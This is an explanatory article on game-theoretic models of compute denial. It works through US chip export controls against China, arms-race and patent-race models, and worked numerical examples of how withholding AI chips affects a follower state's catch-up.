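# Denying a rival computing power: game-theoretic models of technology races between states

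## What compute denial is and what a model of it must contain

Compute denial is a policy of withholding computing power from another state to slow its progress in artificial intelligence (AI). Compute is the amount of computing work available for training and running AI models, and it depends on the number and quality of a country's chips. The main case began in October 2022, when the United States introduced controls on exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Researchers analyse such contests with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The leader is the state that is ahead in the technology and controls an input to it. The follower is the state that is behind and to which the leader refuses that input.

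Chips are the natural AI input to withhold from a rival. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name data, algorithms and compute as the three technical inputs to AI. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, whereas chips are physical objects, and a handful of firms dominate several steps of their production. The American Action Forum reports in *Beyond Chips* that Nvidia, Google and Amazon accounted for 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The United States, Europe and Japan together create 89 percent of the value in chip-making equipment.

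After the leader restricted chips, the follower's developers, of which DeepSeek is the best known, released competitive models at a much lower reported cost. By July 2026 Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, put recent Chinese models only a few months behind American ones. These facts do not establish that denial failed. Without the controls, the follower might have caught up completely, or it might not have learned to use compute as efficiently. The controls may also have restricted its access only partly. Bloomfield and Gordon describe Chinese firms lawfully stockpiling equipment and renting advanced chips through the cloud.

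A low price alone is also weak evidence, because the cost of any fixed result in AI falls anyway. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, before the first chip controls. Judging the policy requires comparing what happened with what would have happened had the leader kept selling, which nobody can observe. A model lets us work out that alternative from stated assumptions.

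### Players, moves and payoffs

The simplest model has two players, the leader's government and the follower. It leaves out others who matter, including chip companies and allies. Chip companies lose sales when their government denies a rival computing power. Bloomfield and Gordon note that in 2022 Chinese orders made up more than 20 percent of sales at firms such as Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm. Allies matter because Dutch and Japanese firms make some of the chipmaking equipment.

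The leader decides what to withhold and from whom. The follower can respond by getting more out of the chips it still has (the efficiency response) or by replacing the denied chips with its own or another supplier's (substitution). Denied chips may still reach it through smuggling, rental abroad or exemptions (leakage). Methods also spread between developers through publication, hiring, copying or theft (diffusion), and export controls on hardware do little to prevent this.

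Payoffs are harder to specify, because the modeller has to decide what a lead is worth. Pilz and colleagues point out that in zero-sum competition a small advantage in performance can bring outsized rewards. In other uses, such as reading handwritten digits, performance reaches a ceiling where further improvement hardly matters, and the leader's advantage fades. A modeller who assumes a zero-sum military contest will therefore value denial far more highly than one who assumes that performance has a ceiling.

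A model must also specify what each side knows. The leader publishes its rules, so the follower sees them before responding but has to guess how long they will last. The leader knows much less about the follower's chip stocks and methods, and may learn of an advance only when a new AI model appears.

### A two-by-two game

A small example shows why the order of moves matters. The leader either sells chips or denies them, and the follower either relies on imports or builds alternatives. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first. The numbers are illustrative, and only their ranking matters.

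| | Follower relies on imports | Follower builds alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader sells** | 3, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Leader denies** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The leader does best by cutting off a follower that has prepared nothing, and worst by selling to one that is working to replace it as a supplier. The follower would most like to buy chips and spend nothing on alternatives, but it fears losing its supply without having any.

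Suppose both sides choose at the same time. Denying gives the leader a higher payoff whatever the follower does (4 against 3, or 2 against 1). The follower can therefore expect denial, and its best response is to build (2 against 1). The leader denies, the follower builds, and each gets 2. This is the table's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Both would be better off if the leader sold and the follower relied on imports, but the leader would then gain by switching to denial.

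In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits first and the follower responds after seeing the move. If the leader denies, the follower builds and the leader gets 2. If the leader sells, the follower relies on imports, because importing gives it 4 and building gives it 3, and the leader gets 3. The leader therefore sells, but this outcome depends on its commitment to keep selling. Once the follower has become dependent, the leader can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by cutting the supply, and a follower that expects this will build from the start. Without a believable promise, both states get 2 again.

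Changing one number can also reverse the advice. If the follower's alternatives are poor, the leader's payoff from denying a follower that builds might be 3.5 rather than 2, and denial is then right in either order. The follower might also want its own chip industry enough to build even while it can buy. If its payoff for doing so is 5 rather than 3, selling no longer dissuades it, and the leader should again deny. American officials have described China in roughly this way. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) that Beijing had mandated and rewarded a national effort at self-sufficiency. The agency was defending its own controls two years after they began, so its statement is weak evidence of what China would have done without them.

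A yes-or-no choice also leaves out time. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) offers a way to include it. The paper is about whether a laboratory should withhold an AI model, but its structure also applies to a state deciding whether to withhold chips. An actor that cannot get the thing directly finds a substitute after a random delay, and each route to a substitute has a rate, the chance of success per unit of time. The rates of independent routes add up, and the expected wait is one divided by their sum. If home-made chips, smuggling and better algorithms have yearly rates of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the expected wait is one year. Stopping the smuggling entirely raises it to 1/0.7 years, or about 17 months.

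The actor can also try harder. In Commey's model effort *e* raises the total rate from a base *b* to *b* + *ke*, where *k* is the productivity of effort. With *v* for the value of access, *c* for the cost of effort and *r* for the rate at which the actor discounts the future, the best effort satisfies

*ce* = *vk* / (*b* + *ke* + *r*)²

If the leader closes a route, *b* falls, the right-hand side grows and the follower puts in more effort. The extra effort never makes up the whole loss, because if the total rate recovered to its old level, the right-hand side would also return to its old value and the follower would have no reason for the extra effort. So in a model of this type, denial provokes a response but still causes some delay. For denial to speed the follower up, the model would need to include something else, such as skills that grow with practice or a home market that protection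 makes profitable. Commey's model also lacks a race because each actor's payoff is independent of what the others do. Commey leaves a full Stackelberg version to later work.

### Effective compute and three ways of catching up

Fewer chips need not mean proportionally weaker models, because developers differ in what they get from each chip. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a unit of compute. Multiplying the two gives effective compute:

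*E* = *C* × *A*

where *C* is compute and *A* is algorithmic efficiency. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated how fast *A* grows. They fitted a statistical model to about 231 language models and found that the compute needed for a set level of performance halved roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, and omits gains from later refinements.

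Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and the follower has 25, and both begin with an efficiency of 1, so their effective compute is 100 and 25. If efficiency doubles every eight months, the pace Ho and colleagues estimate, it quadruples in sixteen months. The follower then has an effective compute of 25 × 4 = 100, the leader's starting level, without any extra chips. But the leader uses the same methods, so its effective compute has risen to 400.

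A fourfold shortage of chips therefore delays the follower by sixteen months in this example. The delay is shorter if both sides keep adding chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. If both countries' compute grows at that rate and the follower always has a quarter of the leader's total, the leader's effective compute rises almost twelvefold a year, and the follower passes each milestone only about seven months after the leader. This bears on the puzzle because a follower can lag by only a few months despite a large and lasting shortage of chips.

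The formula is a simplification because the value of a method can depend on how much compute its user has. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. They found the transformer 7.9 times as efficient at a lenient standard of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at a stricter one, which takes more compute to reach. They estimate by extrapolation that the transformer and a better rule for balancing model size against data account for 88 percent of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct (on a logarithmic scale). A follower that hopes to compensate for fewer chips with better methods would therefore gain less from inventions of this sort than the leader does. How much less is uncertain, because the experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, and a large Chinese developer works at a far larger scale.

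"Catching up" can mean three different things, and the numbers above keep them apart:

- **Reaching a fixed capability.** The follower does this when its effective compute arrives at 100, whatever the leader has by then. Pilz and colleagues call the underlying trend the access effect: a given level of performance gets cheaper, and more actors can afford it.
- **Matching the leader's best.** This requires 400 at the same date, and so an efficiency four times the leader's. Pilz and colleagues describe a performance effect that works against the follower here, because the improvements that help small budgets also raise what large budgets can do.
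- **Matching the leader's scale of use.** A finished model needs compute every time somebody runs it. With a quarter of the chips and equal efficiency, the follower can run a quarter as many copies, even of an identical model.

A cheap and competitive release is good evidence of the first kind of catching up, some evidence of the second, and almost none of the third. Which kind matters depends on what the leader fears. One model may be enough to help design a weapon, but running an economy full of AI workers takes a large number of chips.

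### The American controls and their stated aims

The controls began on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, restricted China's access to advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them (*Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). In October 2023 the bureau stopped using the speed of links between chips as a test and added a limit on performance density to prevent workarounds (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). It also began to require licences for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China. In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and to 24 types of manufacturing equipment. It also added 140 names to the Entity List, a register of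 organisations subject to special licence requirements.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended export controls to most of the world. According to *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the rule exempted 18 allies and capped most other countries at about 50,000 advanced chips each, with larger allowances for buyers that met security standards. The Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cited the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries.

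The next change loosened the controls on China itself. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January 2026, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what its maker ships to American users, and the exporter must certify that American orders will not be delayed. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, calculate that the change cuts the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. That figure measures chip performance, not the number of chips China receives, which depends on the cap and on how many licences officials grant. In November 2026 the bureau addressed remote use of chips in third countries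 with *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

Officials have given several aims for the controls, and these imply different kinds of success. The 2022 announcement focused on weapons, military decision-making and surveillance, which suggests keeping China below certain fixed capabilities. Three weeks earlier, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), Sullivan had dropped the old policy of staying a couple of generations ahead and said that the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. By that standard, success depends on how far China trails the leader's best. According to Axios' *Biden administration announces new restrictions on exporting AI chips to China* (2023), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the goal as limiting access to chips "that could fuel breakthroughs in artificial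 intelligence". The December 2024 release named two objectives, slowing China's advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry, so it treated substitution as a target in its own right. The 2026 rule refers to keeping China's computing capabilities from exceeding American "capabilities or supply capacity", which is closer to a concern with scale. In the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler added that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

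These are all aims of denial. Coercion is a threat to withhold an input unless the follower makes a concession, and if it works, the leader never has to carry it out. The October 2022 package contains an example of each. Its chip restrictions included no condition that Beijing could meet to have them lifted. But the bureau also announced that it would put foreign firms on a watch list if their government blocked American inspections for 60 days, and would begin moving them to the Entity List if the obstruction continued. A government could avoid that penalty by letting the inspectors in. The two policies conflict, because a threat to cut supplies works only on a follower that still depends on them, and denial gives the follower a strong reason to end that dependence.

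The record also makes it hard to treat Washington as the committed first mover of a Stackelberg game. Bloomfield and Gordon describe a policy that has swung between strict and lax as chip companies pressed for relief. In the two-by-two game, neither a promise to sell nor a threat to deny is very credible when the leader may reverse it within the year. The follower is then better off buying what it can while sales are open and still building alternatives.

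## How arms-race and research-race models treat leaders and followers

In the two-by-two game each side moves once, but rival states react to each other for years. Two older families of models describe that process. Arms-race models track how much each side builds in response to the other. Research-race models, which come from the economics of patents, describe how hard each competitor works when the first to finish takes most of the reward. Economists have begun to apply patent-race theory to AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), for example, models laboratories that race while sharing a risk of catastrophe. In most of this literature, the leader is whoever is ahead and has no control over what the follower can buy. Modelers therefore have to represent denial as a change in one of the follower's parameters, usually its costs.

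### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. His model has one equation for each side. With *x* for the leader's level of arms and *y* for the follower's,

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *αx* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *βy* + *h*

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two arsenals grow. The coefficients *k* and *l* measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms, while *α* and *β* measure the fatigue and expense of keeping up its own. The constants *g* and *h* stand for grievances, and are negative when a side is content. Growth stops on both sides at one pair of levels:

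*x*\* = (*βg* + *kh*) / (*αβ* − *kl*)

*y*\* = (*lg* + *αh*) / (*αβ* − *kl*)

The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* show that the two sides settle at a stable level of arms only if cost restrains them more strongly than they react to each other (*αβ* > *kl*). If *kl* is larger and both sides have grievances, each round of building provokes a bigger one and arms grow without limit.

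Richardson tried the model on the years before 1914. The combined military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. If the two alliances had the same coefficients, as he assumed, the yearly increase should rise in a straight line with the total. It did, with a slope of 0.73, which implied an unstable race, but the fit rests on four data points. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, notes that budgets can also grow exponentially for purely domestic reasons, and that most surveys of later statistical work have found limited evidence for stable equations of this type. The model fitted India and Pakistan better than most cases from 1962 until 1997, around the time both went nuclear.

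Denial acts mainly on *β*. Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, described *α* and *β* as measures of the objection to the cost of rearmament, and withholding an input makes each unit of capability cost the follower more. Suppose *k* and *l* are 1, *α* and *β* are 2, and *g* and *h* are 3. Both sides then settle at 3. If denial raises *β* from 2 to 3, the follower settles at 1.8 and the leader, with less to fear, settles at 2.4. The leader therefore gains a lead while spending less than before. A large enough rise in *β* can also end a runaway race by raising *αβ* above *kl*.

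A follower may well regard denial as a hostile act, in which case *h* rises too. In this example, an increase in *h* from 3 to 6 returns both the follower's and the leader's arsenals to 3. The leader has gained nothing, and the follower now maintains the same arsenal at a higher cost and with a greater grievance. The equations don't determine which effect is larger, so both hawks and doves can use the model to support their position.

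Richardson's model is of limited use for technology races because the states in it don't plan ahead. He wrote that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think", so they cannot represent a follower that expects denial and stockpiles chips beforehand. The model also usually measures arms by spending, which leaves out the efficiency response, since, as Smith points out, countries differ in how much capability they get from the same money. Smith also cites an argument that goes beyond Richardson's framework. Brito and Intriligator (1999) argue that where a technology has increasing returns, the dominant side pulls further ahead in it, which gives everyone else a reason to compete with a different technology.

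### Racing for a single prize

In a patent race, each player chooses its effort with the other's response in mind. The early models, among them Loury (1979) and part of Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), assume that a firm's chance of discovery depends only on its current effort. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, object that this is hardly a race, because past work doesn't improve a firm's chances. No firm can pull ahead, so all of them compete hard until one succeeds.

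These models do explain effort, though. Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, give a convenient version. Let *p* be a firm's speed, meaning its chance of success per year, and *c*(*p*) the yearly cost of working at that speed. The prize is *W*, the discount rate is *r* and the rival's speed is *q*. The race is then worth

*V* = (*pW* − *c*(*p*)) / (*r* + *p* + *q*)

to the firm, and its best speed satisfies

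*c*′(*p*) = *W* − *V*

Each firm in a research race speeds up until the cost of a little more speed equals the gain from winning. That gain is the prize minus the value of still being in the race, which the firm gives up when it wins. A faster rival lowers the value of still being in the race, which raises the gain from winning, so each firm works harder when the other does.

Denial that slows the follower can also slow the leader, which has less to fear from a slower rival. Suppose the prize is 1, there is no discounting, and running at speed *p* costs each side *p*²/2. Each side then chooses a speed of 0.67. If denial doubles the follower's cost to *p*², the follower's speed falls to 0.38 and the leader's to 0.57. The follower still wins about 40 percent of the time, and the first discovery by either side takes nearly 13 months on average, up from nine.

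### When a small lead ends the race

Preemption occurs when a small lead makes a follower abandon the race. Dasgupta and Stiglitz found it in a second model, in which research involves no luck. Fudenberg and colleagues later showed that it can occur even when luck matters a great deal.

In one research-race model, two firms gain experience at the same pace, and each firm's chance of discovery rises with its experience. One firm starts slightly earlier. The prize is large enough to support one firm, but if both stayed to the end, each would expect to lose money. Under these conditions, the follower quits immediately, however small the leader's head start.

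The argument works backwards from a later stage of the race. Research loses money at first and becomes profitable only once a firm has enough experience. Since both firms learn equally fast, the leader is the first to reach the point at which continuing is profitable even against an active rival. From then on the leader will never leave, so the follower, which would still expect a loss, would have to. The follower can foresee this from the first day, so it spends nothing on research. It gives up even though it could have won by luck, perhaps with nearly the leader's chance, because it had no way to become the more likely winner.

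Competition returns if the follower can leapfrog, that is, pass the leader without first drawing level. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. If research has stages, such as a basic invention followed by development, a follower may complete the first stage by luck while the leader is still working on it. The former leader may then drop out. A follower can also make progress that the leader does not see in time.

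In their model of hidden progress, a firm can stop, advance one step, or sprint two steps at more than twice the cost in each period. It sees its rival's move only after the period ends. A follower gambles if it is one step behind and gives up if it is further back. Rivals that are level both sprint, provided the finish is near enough for the prize to cover the cost.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, one step costs 8 and a two-step sprint costs 20. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If the leader takes a single step, a follower who sprints ties and gets an even chance of the prize, worth 50. If the leader sprints too, it finishes further ahead and wins. In equilibrium, both sides randomize so that neither is predictable. The leader takes the single step 40 percent of the time, and the follower gives up 76 percent of the time. The follower wins just under 5 percent of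 such races and, after costs, breaks even on average.

In this model, delaying the follower helps the leader a great deal if it moves the follower from one step behind to two, but not at all if the follower was already two behind. Better intelligence can have the same effect as denial. The sooner each side sees the other's effort, the smaller the lead needed to make the follower give up, until any lead is enough. In AI, the leader may not see the follower's effort until the follower releases a new model. A larger prize helps the follower, because it makes the gamble worth taking even when the finish is further away.

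### Why leaders often outwork followers

In most races, both sides compete for some time, so models also examine how hard each one works. Harris and Vickers (1985) studied a race without luck in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* and found that the winner often behaves as if it had no rival. Who wins depends on how much each side values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress. Harris and Vickers (1987) added uncertainty in *Racing with Uncertainty* and found that effort depends on the rival's position. The leader works harder than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap narrows.

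Grossman and Shapiro also prove that the leader works harder than the follower in a race with two equally hard stages. In their model, a leader in the final stage gets the whole prize from its next success. The follower's next success only brings it level, and it must then win the final stage against an active rival, so it has less to gain from the same amount of work.

The table extends the earlier example to two stages, with the same prize and costs. Each cell gives the leader's yearly chance of success at its current stage, then the follower's. In the top row the two sides are level, so "leader" there means only the side that does the denying.

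| Position | Equal costs | Follower's cost doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Both in the final stage | 0.67, 0.67 | 0.57, 0.38 |
| Leader one stage ahead | 0.38, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.10 |

With equal costs, the follower works at a pace of 0.25 when it is a stage behind and 0.67 when it is level. Denial lowers the follower's pace when behind to 0.10 and cuts its chance of catching up before the leader finishes from 40 percent to 29 percent. The leader also slows, from 0.38 to 0.25. Denial therefore helps a government that wants to stay ahead, but it delays one that wants the technology soon.

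A follower may also leave the race after falling behind. In Grossman and Shapiro's model, it does so if being level with the leader is worth less than the lowest average cost of making progress, which is more likely when fixed costs are high or the prize is small. Denial raises that cost directly. Grossman and Shapiro also ran simulations over a wide range of parameter values, and the firm that fell behind never worked harder than it had at the start. They could construct an example in which it would, so the result is only a tendency. Still, it is evidence against the idea that falling behind in itself makes a follower work harder. If denial does have that effect, the reason has to be something other than the follower's position in the race, such as a change in the value of particular kinds of research.

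### Step-by-step innovation and the chip foundries

A patent race ends when one firm wins, but technologies such as chips improve generation after generation. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) models an industry in which a laggard must catch up with the leading technology before it can compete for the lead. Firms tend to put in the most effort when they are level, because getting one step ahead lets a firm escape a close competitor, and a firm already ahead has less competition to escape.

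Copying brings laggards level more often, which makes everyone work harder, but it also shortens the time a leader is rewarded for being first. The published version (2001) concludes that a little imitation almost always raises growth and that too much lowers it. A leader that uses denial to keep a rival far behind may therefore lose some of its own progress. A security ministry may accept that loss, because it is not trying to maximise the industry's growth.

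Chip-making fits the step-by-step picture closely. In *Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions*, Miao (2024) examined foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. More than 90 percent of their upgrades since 2003 moved a firm forward by a single generation. The Chinese foundry SMIC, one of the few exceptions near the frontier, jumped from 28 nanometres to 14 and from 14 to 7, but its capacity in each of those generations was at most about 5 percent of the world total.

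Miao's data also suggest why laggards give up. The price of a given generation of chips falls quickly after launch, but the cost of building a factory for it hardly changes, so latecomers pay about as much as early entrants and earn much less. Among the four largest specialist foundries, only the Taiwanese leader TSMC consistently made an operating profit. By 2023, four firms worldwide were still pursuing the most advanced chips, including firms that also design their own.

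One advantage followers have is that they can learn from what the leader has already done. Miao estimates that a follower pays 22 percent of the leader's unit cost of research for the same technology. The 95 percent interval runs from 7 to 92 percent, so the data are compatible with a very large advantage or almost none.

The model can also test a form of restriction. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 gives subsidies to chip makers on the condition that they do not expand in countries such as China. Miao simulates this by barring TSMC and Samsung from building capacity in China and by making it harder for SMIC to learn from them. If SMIC invests at all, its research effort *d* satisfies

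*d* = √(*δG* / *c*) − 1

where *G* is its gain from a successful upgrade, *c* its unit cost of research and *δ* a discount factor. What matters is the ratio of *G* to *c*, and the policy raises both. Learning less from foreigners increases the cost. But if trade breaks down while foreign firms have no factories in China, SMIC has the Chinese market to itself, and this increases the gain.

With a 20 percent risk of such a breakdown, the restriction raises SMIC's gain from its next upgrade by 113 percent, so it slows SMIC only if it also multiplies SMIC's research cost by more than 2.13. If a breakdown is certain, the cost has to triple before SMIC stops advancing. If the risk is low, SMIC makes limited progress even when it can learn from foreigners as easily as before.

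These figures come from a simulation of a different policy, which bars foreign factories from China but does not restrict chips or machines. Export controls should also create a protected market, since a country that cannot buy foreign chips leaves that demand to its own producers. Miao notes that export controls push the risk of disruption in China towards the high end, where protection matters most. But the simulation does not withhold equipment, and industry insiders told Miao that each new generation depends on better machines. If a follower cannot get those machines, the cost of its next step may rise far more than two- or threefold, and a protected home market would then not be enough to keep it advancing.

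### Denial as raising a rival's costs

Salop and Scheffman (1983) called the strategy of harming a competitor through its inputs "raising rivals' costs" and pointed out that a firm can profit from it without driving the rival out of business. A market with two sellers shows how this works and how it affects the rival's incentive to innovate.

The model is Cournot competition, in which each side chooses how much to produce and the total sets the price. Miao's foundries compete in the same way. Let the price be 100 − *Q*, where *Q* is total output, and let each side have a cost of 20 per unit. A side's best output, once both have adjusted, is

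(100 − 2 × its own cost + its rival's cost) / 3

and its profit is the square of that output. At a cost of 20 each, both produce 26.7. Denial then raises the follower's cost to 50, because it has to make do with smuggled or inferior inputs.

| | Before denial | After denial |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's output | 26.7 | 36.7 |
| Follower's output | 26.7 | 6.7 |
| Price | 46.7 | 56.7 |
| Leader's profit | 711 | 1,344 |
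| Follower's profit | 711 | 44 |
| Worth to the follower of a one-unit cost cut | 36.0 | 9.3 |
| Worth to the follower of a substitute costing 20 per unit | 0 | 667 |

The leader nearly doubles its profit even though the follower stays in the market. Part of the gain comes from buyers, who pay 10 more per unit.

The last two rows matter most for innovation. They show that denial weakens the follower's motive for small improvements but creates a motive to replace the denied input entirely. The follower's reward for cutting its costs by one unit falls by about three quarters because it produces so little after denial. A full substitute for the input had no value while the follower could buy the original at the same cost, but after denial it would bring output back to 26.7 and add 667 to the follower's profit.

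The value of a saving also grows faster than its size, because each further cut applies to a larger output. Lowering the follower's cost by 10 raises its profit by 133, lowering it by 20 raises profit by 356, and lowering it by the full 30 raises profit by 667. If stricter denial puts the follower's cost at 60, it sells nothing, and a saving of one unit adds less than half a unit of profit, while a full substitute adds 711.

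The example separates small gains from large ones, so it does not predict that a restricted country will neglect efficiency and build chip factories. A training method that cut the follower's cost from 50 to 20 in one step would be worth the same 667 as a domestically made chip that did so. A follower may also improve the older equipment it has. *Predicting one type of technological motion?* (Filatrella and De Liso, 2019) models this behaviour in firms, known as the "sailing-ship effect". In the model, the returns to improving a threatened technology shrink as it nears its physical limit.

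A follower may also have a motive to develop a substitute but lack the ability. If the figures are yearly and the follower discounts the future at 10 percent, a substitute is worth about 6,670 if denial lasts forever. The follower has no commercial reason to fund a project that costs more than that. If it expects the leader to deny the input in only half of all years, a substitute is worth about half as much. A leader that keeps changing its policy therefore weakens the follower's motive to replace the leader's chips, but does not remove it.

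### What the models leave out

Firms in the patent-race models drop out when they expect to lose money. A state that regards falling behind as a threat to its security may stay in the race at a loss, which undermines preemption in particular. Fudenberg and colleagues had to assume that two firms could not both profit from staying to the end, because a head start could not drive out a firm that would continue whatever its rival did. Richardson's equations include fear and grievance but do not model choices. The patent-race models do, but they leave out those motives.

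The Cournot example illustrates the possible effect of a security motive. If the follower's government pays its producers 30 for every unit they make, it cancels the effect of denial on their costs. Output returns to 26.7 and the producers' profit to 711, at a public cost of 800 a year. The country as a whole is then 133 a year worse off than if it had accepted its reduced position. A government that cared only about profit would not pay the subsidy, but one that valued keeping pace at more than 133 a year would, and the leader's extra profit would disappear even though the follower had invented nothing.

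A security contest may also lack a finish line. Smith repeats a historian's warning that arms races, unlike athletic races, have no clear start or end. Step-by-step models handle this better than patent-race models, but a firm's reward in them is still its profit from selling the technology. For a state, a temporary lead might matter enormously during a crisis and very little at other times.

The other large omission is the profit the leader often earns by selling the input it is considering withholding. In the patent-race models, rivals sell nothing to each other, and the Cournot table leaves out the input sales the leader loses through denial. Suppose 10 of the follower's original unit cost of 20 was profit for the leader's chip companies. Before denial, the leader's country earned 711 from the final market and 267 from selling inputs, or 978 in all. Denial raises the total to 1,344, a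 gain of 367 a year instead of the 633 calculated without input sales.

If the follower then completes a substitute at a cost of 20, the leader's producers fall back to 711 and the input sales do not return. Compared with continuing to sell, denial gains the leader 367 in each year before the substitute arrives and loses it 267 in each year after. This assumes the follower would have kept buying if the leader had let it. If the follower was going to build its own supply by the same date anyway, the leader would have lost the sales in either case, and denial costs it nothing after that date.

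## The case that denial preserves the lead

Supporters of denial accept that a follower short of chips will learn to do more with each one, but they argue that the leader can use the same methods on far more chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American developer of Claude, describes algorithmic improvements as "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". If methods multiply compute, a fourfold shortage is still fourfold after both sides adopt them. If finding new methods also takes compute, because researchers test ideas by training models, the shortage may even grow.

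### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues set out the multiplier argument as a model. A developer spends *i* dollars on training. Hardware converts the money into an amount of computing work *b*, and algorithms convert that work into performance *p*:

*b* = *h*(*i*)

*p* = *a*(*b*) = *a*(*h*(*i*))

Both conversions improve over time, so the same money buys a better model each year. On a graph of performance against spending, the relationship is a rising curve, and every better chip or method shifts the curve up and to the left. The leftward shift, a lower cost for the same performance, is called the access effect, and the upward shift, better performance for the same money, is called the performance effect. Because the same shift produces both effects, a method that brings the follower to the leader's old position also moves the leader beyond it.

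Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives illustrative figures for such a curve in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent, and a $100 million model 60 percent. The table extends his pattern to three developers whose budgets stay fixed while efficiency rises. Each cell gives the percentage of tasks solved.

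| Efficiency | Spends $100 million | Spends $10 million | Spends $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 10 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| 100 | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 80 |

Suppose some dangerous capability appears at 80 percent. The biggest spender reaches it once efficiency has risen tenfold, the middle spender after a second tenfold rise, and the smallest after a third. Pilz and colleagues describe the same order for a large investor, a company not trying to push the frontier, and an individual. Amodei guesses that efficiency rises about fourfold a year. At that rate, each tenfold rise takes about 20 months, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach every milestone about 20 months after the leader, however good the methods, as long as both sides have them.

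Some versions of this view also claim that whoever has more compute gains more from each new method. They do gain more effective compute, since doubling efficiency adds 100 units to a stock of 100 but only 25 to a stock of 25. But in the table, a tenfold improvement raises everyone's score by the same 20 points until someone has no tasks left to solve. The leader would pull away in capability only if the methods worked better at large scale or if it kept some of them to itself.

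In the bottom row, the middle developer catches up because the leader has reached a performance ceiling. Pilz and colleagues add that the leader may still stay dominant if it has already built its models into products that customers find hard to leave. Thresholds, by contrast, favor the leader, because the first developer to cross one may have the market to itself until efficiency rises again. For example, language models trained on little compute struggled to write coherent sentences, and became useful for chatbots only above a certain level.

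Pilz and colleagues begin by assuming fixed budgets, shared methods, and developers who use only models they trained themselves. More realistic assumptions about budgets and methods favour the leader. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. Over the same period, the company stopped publishing how it built its models. But a follower that downloads a published model, or steals an unpublished one, gets the capability without paying for the training.

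The model has developers with different budgets but no export controls. Denial enters through *h*, because it reduces how much computing the follower's money buys. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tentatively estimates that compute costs Chinese companies about 60 percent more than it would without the controls, so a given budget buys about 63 percent as much. The group also cites reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025. On these figures, the difference in budgets explains more of the gap than the controls do. But the controls may also have held down Chinese budgets, since companies can't spend money on chips that nobody will sell them.

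### How supporters apply the argument to China

In a January 2025 essay, a week after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, Amodei argued that V3, the model underneath R1, fitted an existing trend of falling costs. He judged V3 close to American models seven to ten months older. If costs fall fourfold a year and V3 was weaker than the leading American models by a factor of two on the scaling curve, it would normally have cost one-eighth as much to train. DeepSeek reported a cost of about $6 million, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions. The argument is plausible, but it depends on Amodei's guess about the trend and on a rough cost figure from Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek.

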